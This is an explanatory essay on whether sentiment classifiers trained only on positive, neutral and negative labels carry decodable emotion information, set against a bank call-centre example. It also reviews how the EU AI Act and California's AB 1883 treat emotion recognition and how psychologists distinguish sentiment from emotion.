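# Whether a model trained for sentiment silently learns to recognise emotions

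## Sentiment models, emotion models and the question between them

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts text or speech by whether the evaluation it expresses is positive, neutral or negative. Companies use it on product reviews, social media posts and customer calls. Emotion recognition is a related task that assigns a named state such as anger, sadness, fear or joy. Some laws treat the two tasks differently. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans most systems that infer employees' emotions from their voices or faces, but the ban does not cover sentiment analysis of written text. This kind of distinction makes most sense if a program trained for sentiment cannot tell emotions apart. Finding out whether it can requires looking inside trained models, which is difficult partly because most published measurements come from general-purpose language models and few from models trained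 only for sentiment.

### How a sentiment classifier works

Most current sentiment classifiers have two parts, an encoder and a small output layer on top of it. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the combination as

Pr(· | x) = Classify(Encode(x))

where x is the input text. The encoder turns x into lists of numbers, and such a list is a representation of the text. The output layer turns the representation into three probabilities, one each for positive, neutral and negative, and the program reports the label with the highest. A travel-site comment that praises the food should come out as positive.

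Developers first pretrain the encoder on a huge amount of unlabelled text, often by hiding some of the words and training the network to fill them in. They then fine-tune the model for sentiment. People label a modest set of texts as positive, neutral or negative, and further training adjusts the model until its probabilities agree with those labels. Developers can adjust the whole model or freeze the encoder and train only the output layer. *PLEX* (2025) describes training the whole network as the typical choice for BERT, a widely used encoder that Google released in 2018. Xiao and Zhu note that even then, there is little labelled data compared with the pretraining data, and the adjustment is slight.

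The output layer can be tiny. In *Prompt-Based Approach for Czech Sentiment Analysis* (2025) it is a single linear step:

P(y | x) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the representation of the whole text, W is a table of weights with one row per label, b is a constant for each label, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the smaller standard version of BERT, h holds 768 numbers. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the three scores, so two independent quantities determine them, and nothing else in h affects the output. Two texts can therefore have quite different representations and receive identical probabilities. This makes the three probabilities a poor guide to what h contains, although the arithmetic does not show that h contains anything about emotion.

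The only difference that matters here between an emotion classifier and a sentiment classifier is their labels. *GoEmotions* (2020) introduced 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators had labelled using 27 emotions and a neutral category. It fine-tuned BERT on these comments under three sets of labels. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was .46 for the full list of emotions, .64 for six coarse emotions and .69 for a sentiment grouping. The encoder and the comments stayed the same, but the number of rows in W changed with the number of labels. Developers can also change the labels after training. Xiao and Zhu describe removing the output layer from a model trained on sentiment and fitting a new one for another task. How much new training an emotion layer would need depends on what the encoder already represents.

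Researchers often describe emotions by two scales, valence and arousal, instead of by name. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. *SoftMCL* (2024) rates it from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), with 5 as neutral. Arousal is how activated or calm a state is. Anger, fear and sadness are all unpleasant, but anger and fear usually have high arousal and sadness low arousal.

### A tool for a call centre

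Suppose a bank buys a sentiment tool for its call centre. The vendor fine-tuned it on customer turns that annotators had labelled positive, neutral or negative, but never angry or sad. The tool marks three callers as negative. One is furious after calling four times about the same wrong charge, one is closing her late husband's account, and one has just found a transfer he did not make and is frightened for the rest of his savings.

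The tool comes in two versions. In the transcript version, speech recognition software turns the call into text, and the encoder receives only the words. *A Comprehensive Review on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes an earlier system of this design, built to measure call-centre agents' productivity. In the voice version, the encoder receives the call's audio, including pitch, loudness and pace. Both versions report the same three labels.

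Products much like the voice version are on sale. *Using Amazon Chime SDK voice analytics*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes a feature that predicts whether a caller's sentiment is negative, neutral or positive. According to AWS's *Amazon Chime SDK Call Analytics*, the feature combines the words with acoustic and tonal information. In the same announcement, AWS promises a dashboard of "sentiments and emotions". Amazon's call-centre software is similarly loose about the distinction. It counts customer turns as positive, neutral or negative, but according to AWS's *Analyze conversations using conversational analytics in Connect Customer Contact Lens*, it also offers an alert for when a customer "is getting frustrated".

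Researchers also mix the two vocabularies. *Deep neural networks for emotion recognition combining audio and transcripts* (2019) used 1,842 call-centre calls whose utterances carried "three emotion labels": negative, positive and neutral. Such names are not evidence of what a model has learned internally, since a marketing department can call an ordinary negative score "frustrated". In service calls, sentiment labels do hide a real difference. According to *A Deep Learning System for Sentiment Analysis of Service Calls* (2020), callers usually express their problems as anger or disappointment, and a sentiment model gets one label for both.

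### What "silently learns to recognise emotions" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and a model can satisfy one of them without the others.

On the output reading, a tool recognises emotions if a person can tell from its output alone which emotion the caller expressed. The bank's tool does badly on this test because it gives the furious caller and the widow the same word. The probability behind the word may differ a little between them, but nobody could confidently name an emotion from it.

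The question can also be about the representation. Emotion is decodable if a separate program can work it out from h, whether or not the tool reports it. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts emotion names from h, and checks it on new cases. A model's output can show much less about emotion than its representation contains. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, found this in seven general language models with no special sentiment training. They asked the smallest model to name the emotion in a comment that annotators had marked as love, and it answered "Positive Emotional State". Given all 28 GoEmotions labels, the six larger models chose the right one for only 21 to 26 percent of comments. Probes on the same models still recovered a substantial amount of the fine-grained emotion information.

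On the most demanding reading of the question, the model computes something like anger on its way to the answer "negative", and would answer differently without it. Testing this requires changing the representation and observing the effect on the answer, which a probe does not do. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, ran such a test on two small general models from the Qwen2.5 family. They removed the directions in the representation associated with eight emotions, and compared the loss of sentiment accuracy with the loss from removing random directions, matched for the size of the change. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing the random ones. On film reviews the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for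 multiple tests.

Even the result on tweets is weak evidence that the models use emotion. Four of the eight emotions were positive and four negative, so the directions that separate them also carry ordinary sentiment. Removing those directions should hurt sentiment judgements whether or not the models use emotion, so Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a specifically emotional mechanism.

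The word "learns" can also mislead, because an encoder may acquire emotional distinctions during pretraining, before it is trained on any sentiment labels, and fine-tuning may fail to remove them. A regulator asking what a product can do has little reason to care where the ability came from, but a developer who wants to remove it does, because choosing the sentiment labels more carefully would not remove an ability the encoder already had.

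### The argument

The worry about tools like the bank's amounts to an argument with three premises.

1. A model trained only on sentiment carries information that separates emotions sharing a sentiment label.
2. Carrying that information amounts to recognising emotions.
3. The law restricts recognising emotions, whatever the product is called.

Therefore a permitted product holds a restricted ability, and the restriction works only if someone can measure that ability.

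Premise 1 is an empirical claim about what is decodable. It builds on a finding by Song and Shmatikov (2019). *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* describes how they trained networks on simple tasks and then tested what else they could decode from the representations. Using a network trained to tell indoor from outdoor photographs, they could identify the specific type of scene 31 percent of the time, against 1.4 percent for guessing the most common type. Using a network trained to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews, which is close to a sentiment task, they could identify which of 137 reviewers wrote a review 33 percent of the time, against 16 percent for guessing.

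These results make premise 1 plausible but don't support it directly, since neither network had anything to do with emotion. Emotions may also fall outside the definition of "overlearning", a term Song and Shmatikov reserve for attributes that are not finer versions of the training labels. Anger looks very much like a finer version of "negative", but a kitchen is also a finer version of "indoor", and they count that case. The photograph network also started from layers that others had pretrained on a large image collection, so some of the information recovered from it may have come from that pretraining.

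Premise 2 is conceptual and is probably the one reasonable people will disagree about most. A household's electricity readings contain enough information to work out when the family goes to bed, but nobody would call the meter a sleep detector. One could argue by analogy that the bank's tool does not recognise emotions, because nothing in it turns the information into a judgement that a caller is angry. The reply is that this step may be easy to add. Song and Shmatikov show that one can attach a new classifier to an existing encoder and train it on a dataset too small to produce an accurate model from scratch. If the bank's vendor could do the same with a handful of emotion labels, making the tool recognise emotions would take little extra work, though someone would still have to do it deliberately.

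Premise 3 is a claim about law, and in the EU it has force against the voice version of the tool but very little against the transcript version. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* warn against getting round the ban by speaking of "attitudes". In *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, the trade journalist Fisher (2026) applies the same point to tools sold as "sentiment analysis" that infer anger or stress from the voice. However, the guidelines do not apply the ban to inferring emotions from written text.

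The last step, that the restriction works only if someone can measure the ability, also depends on what the law restricts. It follows if the law restricts what a system is able to do. If the law restricts only what companies do with a system, inspectors could do much of their work by examining outputs, contracts and dashboards. Song and Shmatikov are more pessimistic about measurement itself. They hold that nobody can determine everything a trained model has learned, and conclude that the law cannot regulate learning as such.

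### Why the test has to be anger against sadness

If a researcher probes the bank's tool and finds that joyful and angry callers are easy to tell apart, that doesn't show the tool has learned to recognise emotions. Joy is positive and anger is negative, so a tool that had learned sentiment perfectly and nothing else would pass the same test. The split between positive and negative is also the easiest one to find in a language model. When Iyer and colleagues sorted representations into groups without using labels, the clearest division in all seven general models was into two groups, which matched positive and negative emotion with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 percent.

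Anger and sadness share a label. If the representation contains only sentiment, then among negative calls it offers no help in guessing which emotion the caller expressed. In symbols, with E for the emotion and S for the sentiment label,

P(E | h, S) = P(E | S)

and a probe faced with equal numbers of angry and sad calls will be right half the time. Premise 1 is the claim that this equation fails. A same-valence comparison, one between emotions with the same sentiment label, tests the claim directly.

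A probe can do four times better than chance at recognising 28 emotions without detecting anything beyond sentiment. *ISBC* (2026) divides the GoEmotions categories into 12 positive, 11 negative and 4 ambiguous, with neutral on its own. If all 28 categories are equally common, a probe that can read only the group from h, and guesses at random within it, will be right 4 times in 28, or 14 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent for guessing among all 28.

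Models can fail in this way. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) reports a test of a classifier that, unlike the bank's tool, was fine-tuned on emotion labels. On passages that convey an emotion through the situation alone, without emotion words, it chose the right one of seven categories 5.2 percent of the time, below the 14.3 percent expected from chance. On passages with the usual keywords, it was right 82.5 percent of the time. For most of the emotions in the keyword-free passages, its probabilities were concentrated on disgust, as if it had detected only that something was wrong. A model that detects only this could separate pleasant calls from distressing ones and still be unable to tell the widow from the furious caller.

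Two emotions with the same sentiment label can still differ in other ways. Grief is usually more unpleasant than annoyance, so a probe might separate them by the strength of the negative sentiment alone. Arousal raises a similar problem in the voice version of the tool. Angry callers tend to be loud and sad callers quiet, so a probe could separate them by loudness. Telling anger from fear is a harder test for a voice model, because both emotions are unpleasant and high in arousal.

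## Where the law draws the line

The argument about the bank's tool was based on the assumption that the law restricts emotion recognition. How far it does depends on what information a tool receives, what it infers, its purpose and whose emotions are involved. The EU's AI Act and a new Californian law on workplace surveillance differ on most of these points. Neither has a rule about what a model represents internally, so whether an unused ability to recognise emotions is covered depends on how we read ordinary words such as "purpose", "use" and "infer".

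### The EU rule

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data (quoted in the European Commission's 2026 guidelines on transparency). What a company may do with such a system depends mainly on where it uses it.

- Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.
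- Point 1(c) of Annex III classifies all other emotion recognition systems as "high-risk". A high-risk system is legal, but it has to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight.
- Article 50(3) requires an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the duty to tell people since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The high-risk obligations were also due in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) and postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). If the bank infers callers' emotions from their voices, it must therefore already tell them, but it has about another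 year before the high-risk obligations apply. The duty to tell callers is the same whether the bank analyses calls live or from recordings overnight.

The Act defines biometric data broadly, as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission counts voice, gait, typing rhythm, eye movements and heartbeats among the sources of such data. It also notes that the Act, unlike the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), does not require biometric data to allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The pitch and loudness of a caller's voice can therefore be biometric data even if the bank never uses them to identify the caller.

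The ban does not mention biometric data. Its wording is "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person", without the defined term, and read alone it would cover an employer who ran staff emails through an emotion classifier. The European Commission nonetheless limits the ban to biometric data, so that it matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Commission's reading seems the better one, although legislators may have left out the defined term because they wanted a wider ban. A wider ban would fit badly with the rest of the Act, because an employer could not use the email classifier on staff at all, while a bank that used it on customers would not even have to meet the high-risk requirements.

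Employers' freedom to analyse emotion in text depends on how the 2025 guidelines interpret the ban, not on its wording. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

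The Act also defines emotion broadly. Recital 18, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives eleven examples, including anger, sadness, contempt, satisfaction and amusement. Fear is missing, but the European Commission treats the list as open-ended and elsewhere gives "anxiousness" as an example. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. The Commission counts a raised voice as such an expression, so the definition covers a tool that reports that a caller is angry but not one that reports only that she raised her voice, even though both may use the same measurement of loudness.

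The European Commission also interprets "workplace" broadly, to include virtual and temporary places of work, and it protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job candidates as well as employees. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger unless it uses the results only to train those employees and never shows them to managers who decide on promotion. The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. An employer may not monitor general stress levels or try to detect burnout, and "safety" means protecting life and health, so the bank could not use fraud prevention to justify analysing its agents' emotions.

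The ban does not stop a call centre from tracking customers' anger or impatience by voice, though the system then counts as high-risk. A recorded call usually contains the agent's voice too, which makes the distinction between customers and employees harder to apply. The European Commission discusses a similar problem at football stadiums, where a system that looks for aggressive spectators also picks up the security staff. It accepts that this cannot be avoided entirely, but expects the operator to have safeguards against screening employees. By the same reasoning, the bank should keep its agents' side of the call out of the emotion analysis as far as it can.

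### What the 2026 draft adds

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains the closest official description of a product like the bank's voice tool, an example of a call-centre system that evaluates customers' vocal tone, pitch and volume to gauge how satisfied they are. The Commission classifies it as emotion recognition, even if the company only wants statistics and never identifies the customer. The draft also extends the 2025 warning about "attitudes" to high-risk systems.

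Other examples in the European Commission's draft show that how a result is presented matters little. A police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" is an emotion recognition system, because in the Commission's view it infers anger from physical cues. A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood and shows it only to the wearer is one too. The law leaves some room for tools that measure a crowd and not the people in it. The Commission wrote in 2025 that analysing the general noise and mood level at an event does not infer the emotions of a particular person. The draft, however, counts a concert system as emotion recognition when it screens individual faces and voices to find where the mood is becoming aggressive. A call centre that averages its satisfaction scores over a month looks more like the concert system, since it has to score each caller first.

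The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December.

The delay matters because the duty to tell people already applies. The European Commission's July transparency guidelines repeat the definition of an emotion recognition system but refer readers to the high-risk guidelines for a detailed explanation and examples. A company deciding today whether to tell its callers about a voice sentiment tool must therefore rely on an explanation that may still change.

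### California's law has no biometric condition

California enacted a different kind of rule on 30 September 2026, to take effect in January 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), it forbids employers to use AI workplace surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about" someone's emotional state. The law defines a surveillance tool as one that collects, or helps to collect, "employee data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics, or behaviors" by means other than a person's direct observation.

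That definition includes communications as well as biometrics, so an employer who infers from staff emails that someone is angry is treated the same as one who infers it from her face. The first version of the bill was closer to the European approach. According to CalMatters, it restricted tools that incorporate "facial, gait, or emotion recognition technology", which grouped emotion recognition with two technologies that measure the body. Later versions replaced this list with a description of what the employer is trying to find out.

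The Californian law is narrower in other respects. It applies to employers who use a tool but not to vendors who sell one, and it does not protect students. It defines an employee as a person employed by an employer, so it probably does not protect job applicants either, whereas the EU ban does. It also allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety" without limiting safety to life and health, and it exempts some aviation, space and defence work that employers do under federal rules or contracts.

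The law does not define "emotional state", so it is unclear whether a tool that reports only "negative" has inferred one. It is also unclear whose emotional state the law covers, because it refers to tools used "on employees" but to the emotional state of "an individual". The individual is more naturally read as the employee, since the law as a whole is about surveillance of workers. But the wording arguably also covers a tool that records an agent's calls to detect the caller's anger, so a careful employer would want advice before buying one.

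### Five hard cases

The table applies both laws to tools that an employer uses on its own staff, with no medical or safety reason.

| Tool | EU ban | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment from a written transcript | Probably outside, because the input is not biometric | Unclear, because "emotional state" has no definition |
| Sentiment from the voice | Probably inside | Unclear, but more likely inside than for a transcript |
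| Emotion from typing rhythm | Inside | Inside |
| A count of smiles | Outside, unless the employer infers emotion from it | Probably the same |
| An "empathy" score from an agent's words | Probably outside, because the input is not biometric | Unclear |

**Transcripts.** The European Commission's example of permitted text analysis is a system that infers emotions from writing to define the style or tone of an article. A recorded conversation between an agent and a customer differs from an article, but the Commission also excludes from the ban, in general terms, all emotions and sentiments inferred from non-biometric data. The EU therefore does not distinguish between sentiment and emotion in written text. On that reading, the vendor of the bank's transcript tool could replace its three labels with the names of 27 emotions and still be outside the ban.

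A transcript that contains only words is hard to treat as biometric data, even if speech recognition counts as technical processing of a behavioural characteristic, because the words would be the same if the agent had typed them. The case for treating it as biometric data is much stronger if the software adds notes such as "shouting" or "crying". A vendor could not easily avoid the Act by calling the software that writes those notes a separate product. In its draft, the European Commission proposes to assess such "split architectures" as a whole where their combined purpose is high-risk.

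In California, a tool is not exempt because it analyses a transcript, and the dispute would be about what its score means. An agent who calmly explains that the bank has lost a payment will produce negative sentences, and a tool that marks them as negative has not obviously inferred anything about how she feels. If her manager uses a month of negative scores to identify demoralised staff, it is hard to deny that the scores are being used to infer feelings. The law forbids using a tool to make inferences about emotional states, which, read naturally, would cover what the manager is doing even though the tool never outputs the name of an emotion.

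**Voice sentiment.** The vendor's best defence in the EU is that "negative" is an evaluation, not an emotion. Someone can have a low opinion of a mortgage offer without feeling much about it. This defence is stronger when the tool analyses words than when it analyses tone. If a tool marks a call as negative because the speaker's voice is shaking, the label is based on her condition rather than her opinion of the mortgage.

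The European Commission's examples also suggest that voice sentiment counts as emotion recognition. One is a system that infers that an employee is "unhappy", which is barely more specific than "negative". Recital 18 names satisfaction as an emotion, and the 2026 draft includes gauging satisfaction from vocal tone. The list of systems outside the ban mentions "emotions and sentiments not on the basis of biometric data", which suggests that the Commission would not exclude sentiments inferred from biometric data. This is weak evidence, though, because the phrase was probably not written with this question in mind.

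Still, none of these examples is a voice tool that reports only positive, neutral or negative. The European Commission explains its call-centre example by saying that such systems detect whether customers are happy or angry, and a vendor could argue that a three-label tool does not do this. That argument would probably fail. If so, the bank's voice tool is an emotion recognition system because of what it reports, and finding that its encoder represents anger would not change its legal classification.

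In the EU, whether a tool that infers emotions is legal can depend on its input. Suppose a company uses two tools on an agent who answers customers by chat. One infers from her messages that she is angry, and the other infers it from the speed and rhythm of her typing. In the European Commission's view, only the second uses biometric data, so only the second is banned. If the company used the second tool on customers instead, it would be high-risk rather than banned. The Californian law makes no such distinction, and both tools would break it.

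The European result is hard to justify by the harm to the agent, because her employer learns the same thing either way. A better justification is that people have more control over their words than over their typing rhythm or tone of voice. Recital 44, as the European Commission quotes it, also cites doubt about whether systems can read emotions reliably when people express them so differently, but an employer could misread a message as well.

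According to the European Commission, a supermarket that uses cameras to track whether its employees are happy is recognising emotions, but a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile at the camera is not. Both could use the same camera, model and count of smiles, and differ only in what they conclude from the count. California law has no equivalent of recital 18 but reaches a similar result, since counting smiles is surveillance and not, by itself, an inference about anyone's emotional state.

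**Empathy scores.** Genesys, which makes call-centre software, sells a feature that assesses agents' empathy and emotional intelligence from the language they use. Genesys argues in *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis* that the EU ban covers neither this feature nor its sentiment analysis, because both work from transcripts and use no biometric data. That position is consistent with the Commission's guidelines, and it means that an employer in the EU can score its agents' empathy in every call, as long as the score is based only on their words.

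Genesys addresses only the EU rule, and the same defence would not work in California, where the law covers communications. The company would need to argue that empathy is a skill an agent can show whether or not she feels anything. That is reasonable for a score that rewards phrases such as "I understand how worrying this must be". The argument is weaker if the employer takes the score as a sign that an agent has stopped caring about her customers, because that sounds much like an emotional state.

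### Does an ability that nobody uses count?

Suppose a court disagreed with the Commission about voice sentiment and held that a bare "negative" is not an emotion. The bank could then use its voice tool on its agents. Suppose also that a researcher trained a probe on the tool's encoder and could reliably tell angry agents from frightened ones. Neither the vendor nor the bank wanted the encoder to carry this information, and neither uses it. Does its presence in the encoder make the tool an emotion recognition system?

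On the narrow reading, the Act does not treat a sentiment model as an emotion recognition system just because it has learned to recognise emotions. Article 3(39) defines such a system by its purpose. For the high-risk category, the European Commission's draft says that intended use means the purpose the provider has defined. If that purpose does not include a listed use, the system "cannot be classified as high-risk" on that ground. The provider has to make this assessment before it sells the system. It can reasonably list the product's purposes at that point, but not everything that someone might decode from the encoder, if Song and Shmatikov are right that nobody can determine everything a model has learned.

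The Act's ban on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet offers some support for this reading. Like the ban on emotion inference, it covers "the putting into service for this specific purpose". The European Commission takes the phrase there to mean that the ban covers only tools meant for indiscriminate collection, not every tool that someone could use to build a face database. A sentiment encoder that someone could turn into an emotion classifier is in a similar position to a general-purpose collection tool.

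The broad reading starts from a footnote in the European Commission's guidelines. One condition for the emotion ban is that the system is an "AI system to infer emotions", and the footnote adds that, when a company places a product on the market, it is enough if "the technology is capable of inferring emotions". Read literally, this makes the vendor responsible for what the system can do as well as what it is intended to do. The Commission also relies on capability elsewhere in the guidelines. A collection of faces counts as a facial recognition database if someone can use it for facial recognition, even if it has other purposes.

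There are good reasons to want a rule like this. Providers define the purpose of their own products and have an interest in defining it narrowly. They also lose control of a product after the sale, when a buyer might add an emotion layer to an encoder sold for sentiment analysis. And if one objects to emotion recognition because it intrudes on people's inner lives, a tool that holds such information about every employee may seem objectionable even before anyone reads it. The concern about reliability in recital 44 weighs against such a rule, because it is about wrong conclusions, and nobody draws conclusions from information that stays unread in an encoder.

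How far the footnote extends depends on what "capable" means. Suppose the vendor built an emotion display, then switched it off for European customers but left a setting that turns it back on. That product can infer emotions as sold, so the footnote probably covers it. The bank's tool cannot do so until someone collects emotion labels and trains a new output layer. If the possibility of such retraining made a tool "capable", vendors could not sell employers any voice model that could be adapted to recognise emotions, including an ordinary speech recognition system if emotions were decodable from its encoder. The Commission is unlikely to have meant to ban all of these in a footnote, so the narrow reading is more convincing for information that is merely decodable.

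The law is easier to apply to secondary functions, because somebody does use them. The European Commission gives the example of a university that tracks students' eye movements during online exams to catch cheating, which is not emotion recognition. If the university also uses the system to detect emotions such as anxiousness, the ban applies, even though the system's main purpose is still to catch cheating. A sentiment vendor could not defend an "agent frustration" alert by saying that most customers buy the product for something else.

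The stadium example seems to contradict this. The European Commission leaves that system outside the ban because its "primary objective" is not to assess employees' emotions. But the two cases differ in more than which purpose is primary. The university chose to detect its students' emotions, whereas the stadium operator unavoidably detects its staff's emotions while looking for aggressive spectators, and must ensure that this does not harm them. A company that deliberately added emotion detection for its own workers would find little support in the stadium example.

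A secondary function can also count as emotion recognition without being visible. The call-centre examples in the European Commission's draft include systems that use a customer's anger to decide when to transfer the call to a human agent. Such a system might never show anyone the word "angry", but the Commission still treats it as emotion recognition because it infers the emotion and acts on it.

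This makes one version of silent learning harder to dismiss than the others. Suppose the bank's tool computed something like anger as a step towards the answer "negative", rather than merely carrying information about anger. The vendor could still maintain that the tool's purpose is to rate sentiment. A critic could reply that the tool infers an emotion in order to do so, much as the call-centre system infers one in order to transfer a call. But the call-centre company chose anger as the trigger, while the sentiment vendor may not know that its model uses anger. Since the provider defines the intended purpose, this difference probably protects the vendor. The protection would be weaker once someone had shown the vendor the evidence, particularly if it then advertised the tool as good at spotting upset customers.

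In California the unused ability matters even less. AB 1883 forbids employers to use a tool to infer emotional states, but does not regulate what the tool can do. The text in CalMatters defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes inferences "for explicit or implicit objectives", but those words only determine which systems count as AI. They would not extend the ban to the unused ability, even if a lawyer argued that anger was an implicit objective of the bank's model. An employer who bought the bank's tool and never tried to learn an employee's emotional state from it would comply with the law, however accurately a probe could tell anger from fear.

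## Whether sentiment and emotion are separate things

A vendor that defends its voice tool by saying that "negative" is an evaluation and not an emotion assumes that evaluations and emotions are different. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether they are. Even if they are different, a program that detects one may also pick up evidence of the other.

People who build sentiment classifiers have not settled on one meaning of "sentiment". Mohammad (2015), in *Sentiment Analysis*, notes that "sentiment analysis" can also mean finding the writer's attitude to something, and he counts frustration, joy and anger among the possible attitudes. Munezero, Montero and colleagues (2014), in *Are They Different?*, consider it a major limitation of the field that researchers do not properly distinguish affect, feelings, emotions, sentiments and opinions. If one team labels texts by the writer's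 opinion and another by the writer's mood, their models will learn different things, even if both teams call the result "sentiment".

### The case for separation

The psychologist Klaus Scherer has a detailed scheme for distinguishing emotions from evaluations. *What are emotions?* (Scherer, 2005) defines an emotion as an episode in which most of a person's systems change together in response to an event that she judges relevant to her major concerns. An emotion has five components: a judgement of the event (an "appraisal"), bodily symptoms, an urge to act, an expression in the face or voice, and a feeling. When the bank's frightened customer finds a transfer he did not make, he judges that his savings are at risk, his heart races, he wants to stop the payment, his voice tightens and he feels afraid.

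Scherer contrasts such episodes with preferences, fairly stable likes and dislikes, and with attitudes, lasting beliefs and predispositions towards a thing or person. (The European Commission uses the word more loosely when it warns vendors against renaming emotions "attitudes".) Scherer rates each kind of state on several features. The last column here covers everyday emotions such as anger, fear and joy, which he separates from aesthetic ones such as awe at a painting.

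| Feature | Preference | Attitude | Everyday emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to a particular event | Very low | Very low | Very high |
| Coordinated bodily response | Very low | Very low | Very high |
| Speed of change | Very low | Low | Very high |
| Effect on behaviour | Medium | Low | Very high |
| Intensity | Low | Medium | High |
| Duration | Medium | High | Low |

By these standards, a customer who thinks the bank's mortgage rates are poor has a preference or an attitude, while one who is furious about a wrong charge has an emotion. This distinction supports the vendor's defence.

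The differences in the table may be only differences of degree. Attitudes have an emotional component in Scherer's own account, and a long-standing dislike of the bank that flares up whenever its name appears looks a lot like an emotion. Scherer could reply that the flare-up is an emotion if the body's responses change together, which researchers can in principle measure. But he also says that nobody has ever measured all the components at once. A call-centre tool can't do so because it receives only words or a voice, so it can't apply his distinction even if the distinction is sound for people.

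Philosophers often distinguish sentiment from emotion in a different way. In *The Emotions*, Deonna and Teroni follow an older usage, found in C. D. Broad, in which "sentiments" are lasting dispositions such as love and hatred. Someone who loves another person tends to feel pride at that person's successes, jealousy of a rival and grief if things go wrong. *Sentiment and Emotion* gives the example of friendship, which we feel as sorrow when we part from a friend and as joy when we are about to meet again. A sentiment classifier does not measure sentiments in this sense, because the same friendship can prompt both a sad message and a happy one, and the classifier would give them opposite labels.

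Whether duration separates these dispositions from emotions is disputed. Vendrell Ferran (2022), in *Emotions and Sentiments*, points out that envy between siblings can last a lifetime, that fear can build up over many bad encounters, and that people sometimes feel love acutely. A defender of the distinction can reply that "envy" can mean either a passing pang or a lasting disposition. Vendrell Ferran answers that the two are too alike to be different kinds of state, since they concern the same rival and feel the same when they are felt. She still thinks that emotions and sentiments differ, but in how they relate to their objects.

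The reply from ambiguity seems at least partly reasonable, because "angry with the bank" can describe a caller who is shouting now or one who has resented the bank for months. A tool that analyses a single call is unlikely to be able to tell which. But the philosophers' distinction doesn't help a vendor show that the label "negative" is free of emotion.

### The case for overlap

In *Valence is a basic building block of emotional life*, Barrett (2006) begins by observing that people continually judge whether things are helpful or harmful to them. These judgements alter what she and James Russell call core affect, a bodily state that a person feels as pleasant or unpleasant and as more or less activated. Evaluation largely produces the pleasant or unpleasant part of that feeling. If Barrett is right, a tool that detects negative evaluations detects something close to an ingredient of anger,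 fear and sadness.

Her evidence comes from repeatedly asking people, over several weeks, how they felt. Some used emotion words precisely, while others used "angry" and "sad" interchangeably to mean that they felt bad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one student described terrible sadness and then anger, "because you can't do anything with the sadness". Another mentioned anger, confusion and fear but could not say which it was, only that it was really bad. Across eight studies, everyone conveyed pleasure or displeasure, but only some people distinguished between the emotions they named.

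This complicates the comparison between anger and sadness. If a caller says "I'm angry" but means only that she feels bad, an annotator who labels her call "anger" records a distinction she did not make.

Barrett also doubts that anger is a category found in nature. She compares it with the chin, which looks like one feature of the face but results from two bones that evolved under different pressures. She argues that people likewise see anger in themselves and others, although no bodily or behavioural pattern reliably marks it.

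The usual objection to theories of this kind is that pleasantness and activation are too few dimensions. Scherer points out that very angry and very frightened people would be in about the same place on both scales. He thinks two people who choose the same word for their feelings probably have more similar emotions than two people who give the same pair of ratings. To test how many dimensions are needed, Fontaine and colleagues (2007) compared the meanings of emotion words in three languages, using 144 features of emotions such as bodily reactions and urges to act. In *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, they conclude that four are needed: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability, in order of importance.

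Anger and fear differ in how much control a person feels. *Discovering the sensory, emotional, and interactive experiences of a place* describes a model by the psychologists Russell and Mehrabian that places anger at the dominant end of a scale and fear and anxiety at the submissive end. The furious caller believes she can make the bank correct the charge, while the frightened one believes he has no control over what happens to his money.

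Barrett (2016) replies that, as far as she knows, no modern theory like hers reduces emotions to valence and arousal. An emotion emerges when more basic processes interact, and it has properties that they lack. This answers the objection well, but it also weakens the case that a sentiment tool is an emotion tool, because different emotions can share the same valence, and a tool that detects only valence can't tell them apart.

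Fontaine and colleagues studied the meanings of words, not feelings. That is a serious limitation for a theory of feelings, but it matters much less for a text model, which learns from how people use words. The differences between the words also seem to be systematic. In *The global meaning structure of the emotion domain*, Fontaine and Scherer used such features to assign emotion words to 24 categories, and 82.1 percent of the words across 34 samples were assigned correctly.

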